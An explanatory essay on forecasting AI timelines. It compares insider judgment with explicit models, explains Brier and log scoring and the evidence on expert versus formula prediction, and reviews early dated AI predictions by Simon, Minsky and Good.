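# Insider Judgment and Quantitative Models in Forecasting AI Timelines

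## Timeline forecasts and how they are scored

An AI timeline forecast is a prediction of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated ability, given as a date or a probability. The ability may be modest, such as a certain score on a mathematics test, or as broad as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people at most mental work. Governments, investors and AI companies plan around these dates, but the dates differ. Users of the forecasting platform Metaculus moved their central date for AGI from about 2070 to about 2033 between 2020 and early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND. AI researchers in a large 2023 survey gave 2047 for a similar milestone, machines that outperform people at every task.

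People generally arrive at these dates either by relying on the judgment of someone who knows the field or by building an explicit model, a calculation with stated inputs and a stated rule that anyone else can rerun. Much of the argument over AI timelines is about how far to trust each method. Track records can't yet settle it because no forecast on the most important question has proved right or wrong.

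### Questions with answers and questions without

Some questions about AI resolve within a year or two, meaning that events settle the answer and anyone can check it. One example is whether an AI system will reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by a certain summer. Writing in early 2026, Sarma and colleagues found no resolved forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and they doubt that skill on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones. Someone who can predict whether a model will pass 90% on an exam next year may still have no idea when machines will reach general intelligence.

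Forecasters define AGI in different ways. Sarma and colleagues use the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is close to the wording in OpenAI's charter. Others set the bar at the best human professionals in virtually every cognitive task. Forecasters also date different events, such as the first time such a system exists in a laboratory, its spread into ordinary use, or the point where it visibly changes the economy. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be correct.

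Careful forecasters give a probability distribution over many possible years rather than a single date. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, collected several of these distributions in a review of forecasts from around 2022. One came from Samotsvety, a team whose members had done well in forecasting contests. The team forecast when an AI system would be able to pass for human in a hostile interrogation, matched against a person in the top 5% who could consult experts. It gave a 10% chance that such a system would exist by 2024, 50% by 2043 (the median) and 90% by 2104. Headlines tend to report only the median, which in this case leaves out the 80-year range between the 10% and 90% dates.

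### Where the forecasts come from

The simplest source of a forecast is a single practitioner who builds or studies the most capable AI systems and names a date in an essay or interview. Practitioners may have unpublished knowledge, but they rarely show how they got from it to the date. Surveys collect answers to one question from hundreds or thousands of researchers and report the spread. Tournaments and platforms such as Metaculus collect probabilities on many precisely worded questions and score each forecast, so participants build up a record. Generalists who reliably outscore other participants are called superforecasters.

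Explicit models start from measured quantities such as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations developers use to train an AI model. Sarma and colleagues estimate that it has grown by a factor of four to six a year for leading models since 2010. Better algorithms let developers get the same result from fewer operations, so many modellers prefer effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a developer uses four times as many operations as last year, and its new methods need a third as many for the same result, its effective compute has grown twelvefold. A compute-based model typically combines an estimate of how much computation AGI would take with a projection of when somebody could afford it.

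Trend extrapolation forecasts AI progress without estimating what AGI requires. The forecaster takes a quantity that has risen steadily and extends the trend line to see when it will cross some threshold. Often the quantity is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking them. On MMLU, for example, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, while human experts score around 90%. The leading models then clustered near the maximum score, so the trend could not continue. A newer popular measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

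Judgment and models overlap in practice. Epoch AI sorts forecasts into "model-based" and "judgment-based", but notes that people who forecast by judgment may have taken the models into account along with other evidence. Survey results are numerical but still record opinions. Building a model also takes judgment, because the modeler has to decide which trend to continue and what level of it counts as AGI. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which starts from the computation that brains and evolution have performed, required her to weight several rival estimates of what AGI would take, and these differed by many orders of magnitude. Even the inputs can be partly guesswork. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), an audit of the public data behind AI forecasts, found no estimate of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed systems in its sample (those whose developers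 do not release the trained model). Forecasts are therefore better seen as lying on a range, with a hunch voiced in an interview at one end, a line fitted to published scores near the other, and most of the influential forecasts somewhere between.

### Scoring a probability

Suppose two forecasters, A and B, estimate the probability that an AI system will win a programming contest next year. A says 10% and B says 25%. The system wins. Both thought a win was unlikely, but how much less wrong was B than A?

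The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If forecaster A gives an event a 10% chance, forecaster B gives it 25%, and it happens, A scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and B scores (0.25 − 1)² = 0.56. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. On this score A gets −2.30 and B gets −1.39, and higher (closer to zero) is better.

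| Forecaster | Brier, system wins | Brier, system loses | Log, system wins | Log, system loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10%) | 0.81 | 0.01 | −2.30 | −0.11 |
| B (25%) | 0.56 | 0.06 | −1.39 | −0.29 |

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the Brier score and the log score to papers by Brier in 1950 and Good in 1952. They also warn that some writers flip the sign, so comparing published figures requires checking whether higher or lower scores are better. Forecasters on Good Judgment Open compete on the Brier score, and those on Metaculus compete on a version of the log score.

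Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters get their best average score by stating exactly what they believe. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of forecasting whether a fair die will land on six, with the score equal to the probability given to the correct outcome. An honest forecaster who says 17% averages 0.72, while one who says 5% averages 0.80, so this rule rewards exaggeration. Under the log score, the honest forecast does better, averaging −0.45 against −0.54 for the 5% forecast.

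For the Brier score a line of algebra shows why. If an event has true probability *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is zero when *p* equals *q*. The second depends only on how uncertain the event is, so the forecaster can't change it. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance, so average Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a case with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 about rare events. A forecaster with perfect foresight on the rare events and none on the coin tosses averages about 0.125. Another forecaster, with no insight into the rare events but modest skill on the coin tosses, averages about 0.1 and looks better.

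The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves the score by 0.009 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.3 if it doesn't.

The table also shows that one question proves little. A scored worse because the system won, but would have scored better had it lost. Over many questions of the same kind, A's 10% beats B's 25% on the Brier score if such events happen less than 17.5% of the time, which can't be determined from one contest.

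Calibration is a property of a whole set of forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Good calibration is worth having, but a forecaster can achieve it with little knowledge of the events. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, someone who knows nothing about a conclave of 100 cardinals gives each a 1% chance of becoming pope and is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed observer gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the others. That observer's calibration is worse, because one in five of the "10%" cardinals was elected. The Brier score, where lower is better, correctly ranks the informed observer first, with a total of 0.85 over all 100 cardinals against 0.99 for the ignorant forecaster.

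### Comparing with a mechanical forecast

Even a good score may reflect an easy set of questions. In 1884 Lieutenant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began to issue routine tornado forecasts, 2,803 of them in all, and claimed that between 95.6% and 98.6% were accurate. The National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts* points out that Finley could have written "no tornadoes" every time and been right 98.2% of the time. (Nobody in the path of a tornado would have thanked him for it, which is a reason to distrust plain percentages of correct answers as well.)

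Forecasts are usually compared with two mechanical baselines. The no-change baseline keeps a quantity at its current value, and the trend baseline extends its recent rate of change. Suppose the best AI score on a benchmark was 30 last year and is 40 now. The no-change forecast for next year is 40, and the trend forecast is 50. If an expert predicts 47 and the score turns out to be 52, the expert is off by 5 points, which is better than the no-change forecast's error of 12 but worse than the trend forecast's error of 2.

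A no-change forecast is hard to beat when events are rare or quantities move slowly. AI benchmark scores mostly rise, so beating no-change there takes little skill, and the trend is the more meaningful baseline. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, on a 2022 tournament about threats to humanity, found that individual forecasters failed to beat either baseline. The "Baseline score" on Metaculus uses a weaker comparison. A positive score means only that the forecaster did better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability.

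### Traps in judging a record

A vaguely worded forecast cannot be proven wrong. In October 2024 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", and added that it could take much longer. This is a fair statement of uncertainty, but no particular arrival year would refute it. Sarma and colleagues note that most past predictions about AI timelines were similarly informal, with vague targets and no one keeping track of them.

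Definitions of AGI also change after forecasts are made. When the predicted date arrives, an optimist can accept a weaker definition, and a sceptic can demand a stronger one. Sometimes the test changes instead. Costa compared results for seven systems that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had measured with two versions of its time-horizon tests. Each doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. The margin of error is wide (roughly 1.02 to 1.39) because there were only seven systems, but anyone who joins the two series into one line risks mistaking a change in the test for a change in AI.

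Selective memory also distorts how forecasters are judged. If twenty people each name a different year between 2027 and 2046, and AGI arrives in one of those years, one of them is certain to be exactly right. Interviewers will ask that person how they did it and ignore the other nineteen. Contests have a milder form of the same problem. Paleka and colleagues argue that the top performer among many is probably overrated, because bold bets that happen to succeed are a good way to finish first.

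Deadlines create a less obvious bias. The question "Will AI do X before 2030?" can resolve as yes at any time, but as no only in 2030. Anyone who scores the resolved questions in 2026 will therefore count the cases where AI moved fast and miss those where it is still falling short, which makes forecasters with short timelines look more accurate than they are. Scoring only questions whose deadline has passed, whatever the answer, avoids this bias.

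That leaves few outcomes, and they are not independent. Paleka and colleagues give the example of political forecasts for 2025, many of which depended on a single election. Similarly, someone who guessed in 2022 that AI progress would be fast could have scored well on a dozen benchmarks, but those successes would be closer to one good guess than to twelve. Shared data makes this worse, since 52 of the 71 measurements and other quantitative results in Costa's audit came from a single METR programme. More outcomes will also be slow to arrive. Of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, 38 had known outcomes when the Forecasting Research Institute scored them, and the next batch resolves in 2030.

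## Three views on whose forecasts to trust

No forecasts of AGI have resolved yet, so people decide whom to believe on more general grounds. Some trust practitioners, who work with the systems every day and anticipated developments that others missed. Some trust explicit models, because seventy years of research in psychology found that simple formulas usually predict at least as well as experts. Others think nobody can forecast more than a year or two ahead. Few people hold any of these views in pure form, and practitioners, for example, often argue from trend lines. But the pure versions are easier to test.

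### Trusting practitioners

While working on speech recognition at Baidu around 2014, Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, noticed that models improved whenever he made them bigger, trained them longer or gave them more data. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later gave him a way to think about this: "the models, they just want to learn." In practice, this meant researchers should worry less about clever designs, remove whatever stops a large network from learning, and buy more computation. OpenAI bet heavily on that idea when much of the field thought it crude.

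Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had reasoned similarly in 2011, when he wrote on his blog that his probability distribution for human-level AI peaked at 2025 and had a mean of 2028. He expected computing power and data to grow exponentially for decades, making algorithms that could use them increasingly valuable. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used this history to argue for trusting insiders. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he wrote that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs, understood what was coming, and that they had predicted the previous few years correctly because they trusted the trend lines while others laughed at them.

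Insiders also see results first. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so for seven months its staff could use a model whose abilities everyone else had to guess at. Insiders also know about failed experiments, which companies seldom publish. Some of their knowledge is tacit. A researcher who has watched hundreds of training runs may sense, without being able to say why, that a method will still work at ten times the scale.

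That inability to explain doesn't necessarily make a judgment unreliable. Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they knew. Researchers then took them through particular cases and found a range of cues, some of them missing from the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

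The article is a good test of the case for practitioners because its two authors had studied opposite kinds of experts. Gary Klein had spent much of his career studying experts who succeed, such as fire commanders who think of one plan, imagine carrying it out, and then act on it. Daniel Kahneman had spent his on experts who fail, and his first example was himself. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. He still felt sure after figures from the training school showed that the assessments were worth almost nothing.

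The two expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Following the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, they concluded that intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings up something from memory. Intuition can therefore be skilled only if the environment is regular enough for its cues to be informative and the person has had long practice in it with quick, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is poor evidence of whether their intuition is skilled. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe this as the consensus researchers have reached since the 1990s, after long disagreement over whether experts have any special skill.

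Questions about AI differ a good deal in how well they meet the two conditions:

| Question | Does the situation offer reliable cues? | When does the forecaster learn the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Will this change to the training method help? | Mostly | Within days or weeks, many times a year |
| How will our next model score on a familiar benchmark? | Often | Within months, a few times a year |
| How quickly will businesses replace staff with AI? | Weakly | After years, and people will dispute the answer |
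| When will AI match people at most mental work? | Nobody knows | Once, if at all |

On the first question, working in an AI lab develops intuition fairly well, much as working in a fire station does. Someone who predicts that a new way of filtering data will help may find out within days. Practitioners deserve real deference on this question, and probably on the next model's scores as well.

Forecasting the date of AGI fails the condition about practice, because nobody has seen AGI arrive and learned what the last few years before it look like. It is less clear whether it also fails the condition about regularity. Kahneman and Klein think long-range political forecasting is impossible, and ask readers to imagine the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. AI progress is probably more regular than politics because it depends on computing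 power, which has grown steadily for years, but it also depends on discoveries, investors and governments.

Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for skill at some of a professional's tasks but not at other, similar-looking ones. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will prosper but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Neither the professional nor the audience can easily tell where the skill stops, because short-term successes keep confirming it while feedback on long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". An engineer who has correctly predicted the last five model releases is in this position when an interviewer asks about 2035, because those successes justify confidence on a different question.

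Feedback can also mislead forecasters when they help cause the outcomes they predict. The article retells the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands between beds, and his hunches kept coming true because he was spreading the disease. A milder version could happen in an AI company. If its head predicts that coding ability will improve fastest and then moves staff and chips to coding, the prediction will probably come true, but the head will have learned more about the effects of the company's budget than about AI.

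Defenders of practitioners can still fairly reply that the bet on scaling was itself a long-range judgment, and that it succeeded. Whether that shows skill depends on how many equally confident practitioners bet on something else.

### Trusting explicit models

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the predictions of human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The predicted outcomes ranged from success in education to violent behaviour. The formulas predicted better in almost every study, though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

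Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that even a very simple formula can predict better than experts. He looked at 111 graduate students whom the University of Oregon's psychology department had admitted in the mid-1960s and whom its professors rated in 1969. The admissions committee's original ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the professors' ratings, where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 would be none. A regression on each applicant's test score, undergraduate grades and college selectivity reached 0.38 on students whose results had not been used to fit it. Dawes then put the same three numbers on a common scale and added them with equal weights, with no fitting, and the correlation rose to 0.48.

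The committee's figure is imprecise because a change of rating scale left only 23 students for that comparison, and a correlation from so few people has a standard error of about 0.2. But the general pattern doesn't depend on the Oregon data. Dawes searched the literature 25 years after Meehl and found no study in which clinicians beat a statistical formula that used the same coded information.

Dawes' explanation is that people are good at knowing what to look for and bad at combining what they find. In one study he describes, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded the features they saw and then rated how severe each case was. The ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the doctors had coded did predict survival.

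People are also inconsistent. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using personality tests, then fitted a formula to each clinician's answers. For 26 of the 29, the formula diagnosed more accurately than the clinician it imitated. Each formula used no information that the clinician lacked, but it weighed the test scores the same way every time. The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude from such findings that experts should sometimes ignore most of the evidence and use a formula "that a smart 8-year-old could solve", though they add that discovering the formula takes some expertise.

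*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, is the largest count in this literature. It pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical methods about 10% more accurate on average. By Kahneman and Klein's breakdown, the formula won in 63 studies, the clinicians won in 8, and the other 65 showed no real difference. The result is less one-sided than its reputation, since a formula is a safe choice but very often makes no difference. Kahneman and Klein add that formulas have the greatest advantage where cues are weak, because they can detect a faint regularity and apply it consistently. If the cues for AI timelines are weak, this favours models.

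Philip Tetlock's study of political experts is closer to technology forecasting than studies of medical patients are. According to Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, Tetlock spent almost 20 years asking experts to rate how likely each of three outcomes of a political or economic question was, such as growth below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. Some 284 experts made 28,000 predictions. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same, while formal statistical models did better than all the experts.

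Among Tetlock's experts, those he called foxes, who drew on many sources and readily changed their minds, sometimes beat the simple rule by a little. The hedgehogs, who applied one big idea to everything, did worse than chance. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, the forecasters with the biggest media profiles also tended to do worse than their lesser-known colleagues, so frequent podcast appearances may be a poor reason to trust someone's AI timelines.

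Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Tetlock's study was harder on experts than they deserved. One reason to agree is that someone who knew the subject had already narrowed the future to three sensible options for the random guesser, which is a good part of the work of forecasting. This defends experts against the comparison with chance, but it doesn't excuse their losing to extrapolation.

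Whether or not models are more accurate than practitioners, their errors are easier to learn from. Suppose a modeler assumes that AGI needs 10,000 times today's effective compute and that effective compute grows tenfold a year. The model's forecast is then four years. If growth turns out to be fivefold, the same compute requirement gives 5.7 years, and anyone can see why the date moved. If effective compute grows 10,000-fold and AGI doesn't arrive, the estimate of what AGI requires was wrong. When a practitioner's date passes without AGI, outsiders can't trace the error this way, and the practitioner may not be able to either.

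### Does the evidence for formulas carry over?

The usual reply is that Meehl's formulas worked on repeated, similar cases. A bank that wants to predict which borrowers will default can check its formula against thousands of old loans. Kahneman and Klein list what a formula needs: the right variables, a reliably measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, enough at stake to justify the effort, and conditions stable enough that the formula won't become obsolete. A model of AGI's arrival has enough at stake, but there are no similar cases, and forecasters disagree about both the variables and the outcome. Mellers, McCoy and Tetlock, in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, make the same point about world politics, which they call "algorithm-unfriendly" because the data are hard to quantify and it is unclear which past cases to compare. People still do most of the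 forecasting there, and algorithms help combine their answers.

Decades ago, Dawes offered a partial answer, which was to give each variable equal weight. Fitted weights need around 15 or 20 observations for each variable, but equal weights need none, and they can be used even when the outcome can't be measured. Dawes' example was the long-run professional fulfilment of applicants to graduate school, which nobody could define properly or observe for 20 years. An admissions committee could still add up test scores, grades and letters of recommendation, because it knew that higher ratings on each suggested a better outcome.

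But such a sum only ranks applicants. Similarly, an equal-weighted index of computing power, research staff and benchmark scores might rank AI companies fairly well, but it would not give a year for AGI. To turn a ranking into a date, someone has to decide how high the index must be for AGI, and Dawes' evidence does not help with that decision.

Tetlock's result holds up better against the objection. Wars and elections aren't neatly repeated cases, yet predicting "more of the same" still beat the average expert. But that rule can't predict a break from the past. Gardner and Tetlock concede this when they bring up Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998 despite its famously sophisticated models, and write that such algorithms tend to "work well until they don't".

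### Trusting neither far ahead

Some people think the track records of insiders and models don't matter, because the event is too far away to forecast. Gardner and Tetlock compare political forecasting with weather forecasting. Meteorologists are among the best-calibrated forecasters studied, yet their accuracy declines after a few days, and beyond a week their forecasts are no better than chance. Better science extends that limit somewhat but doesn't remove it. The timing of a sudden change can be especially hard to foresee, even when its causes are known. Before the 2011 revolutions in Tunisia and Egypt, American intelligence analysts had often reported the forces that could produce unrest there. But those forces had existed for years, even decades, before one fruit seller's protest set off the unrest.

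In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) raises the prior question of whether anyone can say how fast AI is improving. Calling progress fast, slow or accelerating requires an interval scale, such as Celsius, on which every one-unit step is the same size. Saying "twice as much" also requires a true zero, which Kelvin has but Celsius lacks. Lewis argues that AI capability has neither. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but it would make little sense to call that pupil 50% better.

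AI benchmarks have the same defect, because the value of one extra percentage point varies widely with the task and the current score. An autopilot that gives the correct control inputs 99% of the time is useless, so nearly all of its practical value comes from the last fraction of a percent. An AI system that makes a scientific breakthrough on 1% of its attempts might change the world, even if it never improved on that rate.

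Lewis finds the problem in each of the more sophisticated measures. For example, METR measured a time horizon at a 50% success rate of 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If minutes measured capability directly, that upgrade would have added more capability than the whole history of computing up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts as one step, the upgrade is 1.3 steps and looks ordinary. Lewis admits that the comparison is a little unfair, because the estimates are very uncertain at that length and the 80% horizon rose less dramatically. But other model generations give similarly odd results.

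Lewis suspects that the exponential curve partly reflects how long people take to complete tasks. Psychologists who time people on tests find that completion times grow roughly exponentially as tasks get harder. If that pattern holds, a model that improves in even steps will pass tasks whose human times keep multiplying. In METR's data, each extra 6 percentage points of raw score goes with about one doubling of the time horizon, so the exponential growth in time horizons corresponds to a fairly straight line in raw scores.

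The Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges dozens of benchmarks into a single number per model, runs into the difficulty in another way. It rests on the formula

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the result into a percentage. With α set to 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty, and one that scores 27% is one unit below it. The stronger model is therefore three units more capable, but only because the modelers chose that particular curve. Lewis points out that a straight line with its ends cut off fits the benchmark results about as well, and spaces the models differently. The order of the models would hardly change. The distances between them, which people use to judge whether AI is speeding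 up, partly reflect the choice of curve.

This matters for the popular claim that AI progress accelerated in 2024. Both the index and the time horizon bend around then, which seems to support the claim, but Lewis offers another explanation. Developers began releasing reasoning models at about the time that testers began writing reasoning-heavy benchmarks, and these newer benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. METR's test suite also joins a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones, and its trend steepens near the join. Lewis calls this analysis far from conclusive, since a real acceleration could produce the same patterns, but it does mean that the two measures may agree because of problems with the underlying tests.

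A forecast about an event, such as the year when AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, doesn't need a scale of capability. Lewis recommends arguing about specific things that people can observe, and thinks economic measures are the least bad summary of progress. Extrapolations depend much more on the choice of scale, because the forecaster has to pick one on which the trend is straight. Suppose the time horizon was two hours last year and is four hours now, and the target is one working month, or about 167 hours. If the horizon doubles every year, it reaches the target in 5.4 years. If it gains two hours every year, it takes 81 years. Both patterns fit the two measurements. A longer series rules out the crudest alternatives but still leaves many others.

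An S-shaped curve is the best-known alternative. If one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, and another starts the same way but has a ceiling of 1,000, they will be at 32 and 31 after five years, a gap too small to distinguish from noise in any AI benchmark. After ten years they will be at 1,024 and 506. After fifteen, the first will have passed 32,000 and the second will be just under its ceiling. Someone with only the first five years of data would have almost no evidence about which curve they were seeing.

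*The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a trend line for AI revenue or abilities settles nothing without a causal account of why the trend should continue. It gives the example of Tesla, whose growth in its best years, if extended far enough, would make the company the entire world economy. Nobody believes this will happen, because people understand what would stop it.

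### Uncertainty in both directions

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped to write the AI 2027 scenario, argues that uncertainty about AI timelines does not imply that they are probably long. He agrees that every exponential trend must eventually flatten into an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, but sees no reason it should do so just when someone analyses it. United Nations demographers repeatedly forecast that falling birth rates were about to level off, but the rates kept falling. Energy forecasters made much the same mistake about the growth of solar power.

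Alexander's favourite case comes from AI. In early 2026 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that METR's time-horizon data fitted an S-curve close to its plateau. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models the same day, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators*, and both stayed on the exponential trend. This counts against the plateau the researchers proposed, but there could still be a higher one. Alexander also collects examples of people who predicted a plateau too early without counting those who predicted one correctly. He does mention one trend that stopped, the airspeed record, which has stood at about 3,500 km/h since engineers reached the limits of the last type of engine that anyone would pay to develop.

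For someone who has no idea why a trend exists, Alexander proposes Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it already has. The reasoning is that someone observing it at a random moment is unlikely to see its very beginning or very end. In the law's simplest mathematical form, a trend that has lasted *t* years has a probability of *t*/(*t* + *s*) of lasting at least *s* more. If the present era of AI scaling began in 2019, *t* is seven. The chance that the trend lasts another seven years is then one half, and the chance that it ends within two is 2/9, or 22%, which is Alexander's figure.

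The rule is a weak guide, and Alexander wonders what such a distribution would mean for AI. Starting the clock in 2017 instead lowers the 22% to 18%. The rule also concerns when a trend changes, and the change could as easily be a speed-up as a slowdown. It can't be used to estimate how far along the trend AGI lies. But it does show that ignorance is no reason to expect an early plateau, and that a confident forecast of "not before 2045" takes as much knowledge as a confident forecast of "by 2028".

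Alexander goes further and puts the burden of proof on those who expect AI to fall short of some alarming level. He says they should either give a quantitative model or accept the rule of thumb. The Effective Altruism Forum essay puts the burden on those who extrapolate. I think many readers would suspect that neither can win this argument by demanding proof from the other.

 

Forecasters can avoid the dispute by spreading their probability over many years. Alexander (2026), in *My AI Opinions*, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, which leaves a 25% chance that it comes later or never. Someone who started from "nobody knows" could end up with similar numbers. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that the evidence is too thin to pin down a date, so people should plan for a range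 of dates. It adds that a community of people working on AI can divide its efforts between early and late arrivals in a way that one person can't.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions, and evidence bears on all of them.

If practitioners are as skilled at forecasting as their admirers believe, their predictions that name a date should come true about as often as their confidence implies, and they should beat a simple trend line on the same questions. The trend line should win or come close if Tetlock's findings carry over to AI. People can already check this on short-range questions, provided they count the failed predictions along with the famous ones.

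The builders of timeline models often have to supply the important numbers themselves, whereas Dawes' formula weighted everything equally, so nobody's hunches could affect the weights. A physicist who blogs as titotal made this criticism of the AI 2027 forecast. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* replies that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that vibes plus modelling beats vibes alone. This is a reasonable defence of building models, but it makes the appeal to Meehl's evidence much weaker, because that evidence came from formulas that replaced the expert's overall judgment.

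In Tetlock's study, access to classified information did not distinguish the better forecasters from the worse ones. According to Gardner and Tetlock, extra knowledge stops improving forecasts at roughly the level of an attentive newspaper reader. An unreleased AI model may be a different sort of secret, since it offers an early look at what people are trying to predict. Access to one should help for as long as the model stays unreleased, but it is much less clear whether it helps with forecasting the decade after that.

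The best evidence for superforecasters comes from a tournament that the US intelligence community ran from 2011 to 2015. Its questions generally looked more than a month but less than a year ahead, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. An engineer's feel for the next model covers a similar span, and so do most tests of trend lines in AI. Anyone who relies on such a record for a date in the 2040s is assuming that short-range skill carries over to a span about twenty times as long.

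## Practitioners' dated predictions and their outcomes

People who build AI have been putting dates on its progress since the 1950s, so we can check their record, but it is messy. We know most of the famous predictions from other people's lists, often without their context, and a journalist may have invented one of the best known.

### The founders' dates

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell were leading AI researchers. With J. C. Shaw, they had written one of the few working AI programs, which found proofs of theorems in logic. In a lecture that year, Simon made four predictions for the next ten years. He predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion "unless the rules bar it from competition", that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, and that a computer would write music that critics valued. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would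 take the form of computer programs or "qualitative statements". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces much of the lecture.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. In 1996, a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a well-known open problem in algebra. The other two predictions are harder to grade, because Simon never said which critics or which theories would count.

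Simon did not think the exercise had failed. In 1998 the philosopher William Rapaport emailed to ask for the source of the chess prediction, and in the exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology". In the same position, Simon added, he would make them again for the same reasons. ("Some people never seem to learn.")

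Simon also wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of "any work that a man can do". Most lists date this to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the originals of many early predictions, dates it to 1960. The claim is a little more modest in context, because Simon was discussing which jobs people would keep, and he expected them to still have an advantage in work that needs flexible movement in rough surroundings or dealing with others face to face. But his prediction about what machines would be able to do was wrong, whether the twenty years ended in 1980 or 1985.

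Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". A generation is a loose deadline, but it had passed by the late 1990s. In 1970, *Life* magazine attributed a bolder prediction to Minsky, that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to exclude this prediction. Minsky denied making it, and the article contained other plain errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

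The mathematician I. J. Good is a less familiar but useful case because he kept updating his prediction. In 1962 he guessed that machines able to take over the hardest problems of science would arrive in 1978, 16 years away. By 1970 his guess for a similar machine was about 1994, give or take ten years, so the expected wait had grown to 24 years.

One reason for these errors is that early researchers thought chess was close to the core of human intelligence, so a machine that mastered it would be most of the way to doing everything else. They were wrong about this as well as about the date, since Deep Blue could only play chess. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973, few experts still discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. John McCarthy, who had named the field, said in 1977 that it would take between five and 500 years, a range so wide that his prediction can't be proved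 wrong until 2477.

### Radiologists, and AGI next year

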